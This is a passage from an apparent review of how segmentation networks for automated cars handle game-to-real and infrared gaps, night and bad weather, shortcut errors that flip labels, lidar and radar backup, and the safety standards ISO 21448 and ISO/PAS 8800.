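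Stillger and colleagues measured success as the share of the gap between game-trained and real-trained networks that a treatment closes. For DeepLabV3+ with both treatments this is

(50.4 − 21.6) / (67.0 − 21.6) = 63.6%

calculated from the unrounded scores. The table gives the median mIoU of three runs on the infrared street images.

| Network | Game images, untreated | Adaptation alone | Diversification alone | Best combination | Real training images |
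|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ | 21.6 | 45.0 | 41.6 | 50.4 | 67.0 |
| SegFormer | 28.1 | 41.8 | 40.5 | 43.7 | 62.6 |
| Mask2Former | 59.0 | 55.3 | 61.9 | 58.8 | 73.5 |

For DeepLabV3+, adaptation alone closed 51% of the gap and diversification alone 44%. The two largely overlap, since together they closed 64% and not 95%. Adding diversification to adaptation was worth 5.5 points. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean. The diversification-only network saw images restyled as a whole, while the best combination restyled about a quarter of the cells.)

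The 63.6% is also the best result from six combinations, on the network with the most to gain. The worst of the six still closed 55% of the gap, so the choice of settings didn't create the effect. For Mask2Former, adaptation lowered the score by almost 4 points, and no combination beat training on the untreated game images. Diversification alone closed a fifth of its much smaller gap.

Segmentation improved most for vegetation, sky and road, by up to 60 points of IoU in DeepLabV3+. It improved least for humans and small objects. Stillger and colleagues note that these classes are the rarest in both datasets and usually appear small. A method that closes most of the gap on average may therefore still leave a large gap for pedestrians.

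The study is only indirectly about darkness. A near-infrared camera gives steadier contrast across day and night than an ordinary one, so changing the sensor is one way to deal with night. But the study doesn't score day and night separately, and most of the gap that the treatments closed was between game images and real ones.

### Have scale and pretraining done more?

On the available evidence, the gains do hold in real darkness, bad weather and other seasons. Stracke and colleagues trained the small SegFormer with and without a pretrained encoder and tripled the usual number of training steps for the networks that started from random weights. The table lists those results beside InternImage's.

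| Network and input | Cityscapes | Night | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer from scratch, colour | 56.1 | 8.7 | 35.9 | 26.5 | 22.3 |
| SegFormer from scratch, grey contrast | 51.6 | 15.1 | 29.1 | 21.6 | 17.7 |
| SegFormer pretrained, colour | 73.9 | 15.8 | 63.7 | 45.5 | 46.9 |
| SegFormer pretrained, grey contrast | 68.7 | 22.8 | 52.7 | 38.1 | 38.9 |
| InternImage pretrained, colour | 86.0 | 55.6 | 84.1 | 74.2 | 74.2 |

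Pretraining raised SegFormer's score by 28 points in fog, 19 in rain and 25 in snow, while the contrast input lowered it in all three. At night, pretraining and the contrast input each raised the score by about 7 points, and using both gave the sum of the two gains.

The contrast input reduced the pretrained network's accuracy more than the untrained one's in fog, rain and snow. This is probably because pretraining on ordinary photographs tunes the first layers to ordinary colours, and some of that tuning does not help with grey outlines. The same mismatch could explain why InternImage, which presumably benefits most from pretraining, lost accuracy even at night.

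Replacing Mask2Former's ResNet-50 encoder with InternImage also raised the night score, from 19.7% to 55.6%, a gain about two and a half times as large as the best from any change of input in the study. Because the swap changed the encoder's design, size and pretraining together, it can't show which of them caused the gain. If the pretraining images included streets at night, the test would also have been less new to InternImage than to the other models.

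InternImage's encoder is convolutional, which is awkward for the view that convolution itself makes a network depend on texture and fail when conditions change.

Stillger and colleagues found something similar. Mask2Former with a large transformer encoder scored 59.0% on infrared streets after training on untreated game images, while DeepLabV3+ reached only 50.4% with the best treatment. Diversification still raised Mask2Former's score to 61.9%, so a strong network can gain a little from explicit debiasing. An obvious next experiment would be to train a large pretrained network with Painting-by-Numbers, which did so well on artificial corruptions, and test it on ACDC. I know of no such experiment.

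InternImage scored 72.0% over all of ACDC, the highest Cityscapes-to-ACDC score in the 2025 comparison. The comparison covered only five designs, so others may have scored higher, but the results indicate which conditions remain hard. Compared with clear daylight, InternImage loses 2 points in fog, about 12 in rain and snow, and 30 at night. It mislabels 2.7% of the pixels in Cityscapes and 12.6% of those in ACDC's night images.

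### What an average hides

For a car, it matters which pixels make up that eighth. A sensible report would count, for each class and distance range, how many objects the network missed and how many it falsely detected. A missed pedestrian can lead to a collision, and a false detection can make the car brake unnecessarily, which is dangerous when another car is close behind.

The count has to include distance because a person's area in the image shrinks with the square of their distance from the camera. Suppose a test set contains one pedestrian at 20 metres who covers 1,600 pixels and another at 80 metres who covers 100. A network that labels the near one perfectly and misses the far one has a pedestrian IoU of 1600/1700, or 94%, even though it missed half the people.

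Bad weather makes it more important to recognise distant pedestrians. At 50 km/h, a car that takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² stops in about 28 metres. On snow it may brake at only 2 m/s² and need 62 metres. At that distance a pedestrian covers about a fifth as many pixels as at 28 metres, so the network has to recognise a much smaller figure in the conditions where it is least accurate.

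The kind of error also matters, because a car would brake for a pedestrian mislabelled as a rider but not for one mislabelled as road. mIoU does not separate these two errors. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues, 2026) does, by dividing the pixels of real objects into three shares: those labelled correctly, those labelled as another kind of object ("flipped") and those labelled as background ("missed"). If a pedestrian covers 20 pixels and the network labels 12 as person, 5 as rider and 3 as road, the shares are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15.

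Achara and colleagues used these shares to study what happens when a cue stops matching the label. They trained networks to segment land birds and water birds on backgrounds of land or water. In one training set the background was unrelated to the bird, and in the other it matched the bird 95% of the time. The test images contained every combination of bird and background equally often. Networks trained on the matched set still found the birds but used the background to decide which type they were. With a ResNet-50 encoder, training on the matched set instead of the unrelated one raised the flipped share from 5.7% to 12.6% and the missed share only from 2.6% to 4.0%. A transformer encoder gave the same pattern.

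Three common remedies barely helped. Changing the loss, training to protect the worst-performing group, and mixing up the backgrounds each left 10.0% to 11.7% of bird pixels flipped.

Street scenes can cause similar mistakes, although nobody has measured them in this way. In most training images, a person whose body overlaps a bicycle is riding it, so a network might label someone pushing a bicycle through snow as a rider. Colour can also mislead a network if it has learned that large yellow vehicles are buses. The three shares count only pixels where a real object exists, so invented objects need a separate tally.

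Achara and colleagues also propose a warning signal that needs no correct labels, which a car could compute as it drives. For each pixel that the network assigns to an object, they take the probabilities of the two possible objects, rescale them to add up to 1, and compute the entropy:

r = −p₁ · ln p₁ − p₂ · ln p₂

An even split gives 0.69, and a split of 90 to 10 gives 0.33. Images with a high average contained most of the flips. However, the signal misses confident errors, which a network that has thoroughly learned a shortcut may make.

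### Other sensors and the safety standards

Many automated cars use lidar or radar as well as cameras. Lidar measures distance with its own laser pulses, so it works as well at night as by day and is unaffected by the colour of a pedestrian's coat, but falling snow and thick fog scatter the pulses. Radar penetrates both but produces a much coarser picture, which makes it hard to distinguish a pedestrian from a parked car beside them.

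A second sensor helps less if it tends to fail when the first one does. If a camera and a lidar each miss 10% of pedestrians, and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same person 1% of the time. If heavy snow causes most of the misses in both, the figure could be close to 10%. Their errors should be largely unrelated at night, the condition that segmentation networks handle worst, so adding lidar should help more there than in a snowstorm.

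Two international standards address this kind of weakness. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as a working camera system failing to recognise a pedestrian against low sun. It requires developers to define the conditions in which the system may operate, look for circumstances within them that trigger dangerous behaviour, and show by analysis and testing that the remaining risk is acceptable. Under ISO/PAS 8800, which sets safety requirements for AI in road vehicles, the training and test images should also represent the intended operating conditions, and developers should look for gaps in the data.

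Cityscapes has such a gap because its team recorded no images at night or in winter. A developer who trains a network on it can add images from those conditions, test on real night and winter images to show that the network copes without that extra training, or bar the system from driving at night and in snow. Unlearning colour would at most help with the second option, and a higher score on inverted daylight images wouldn't replace those tests.
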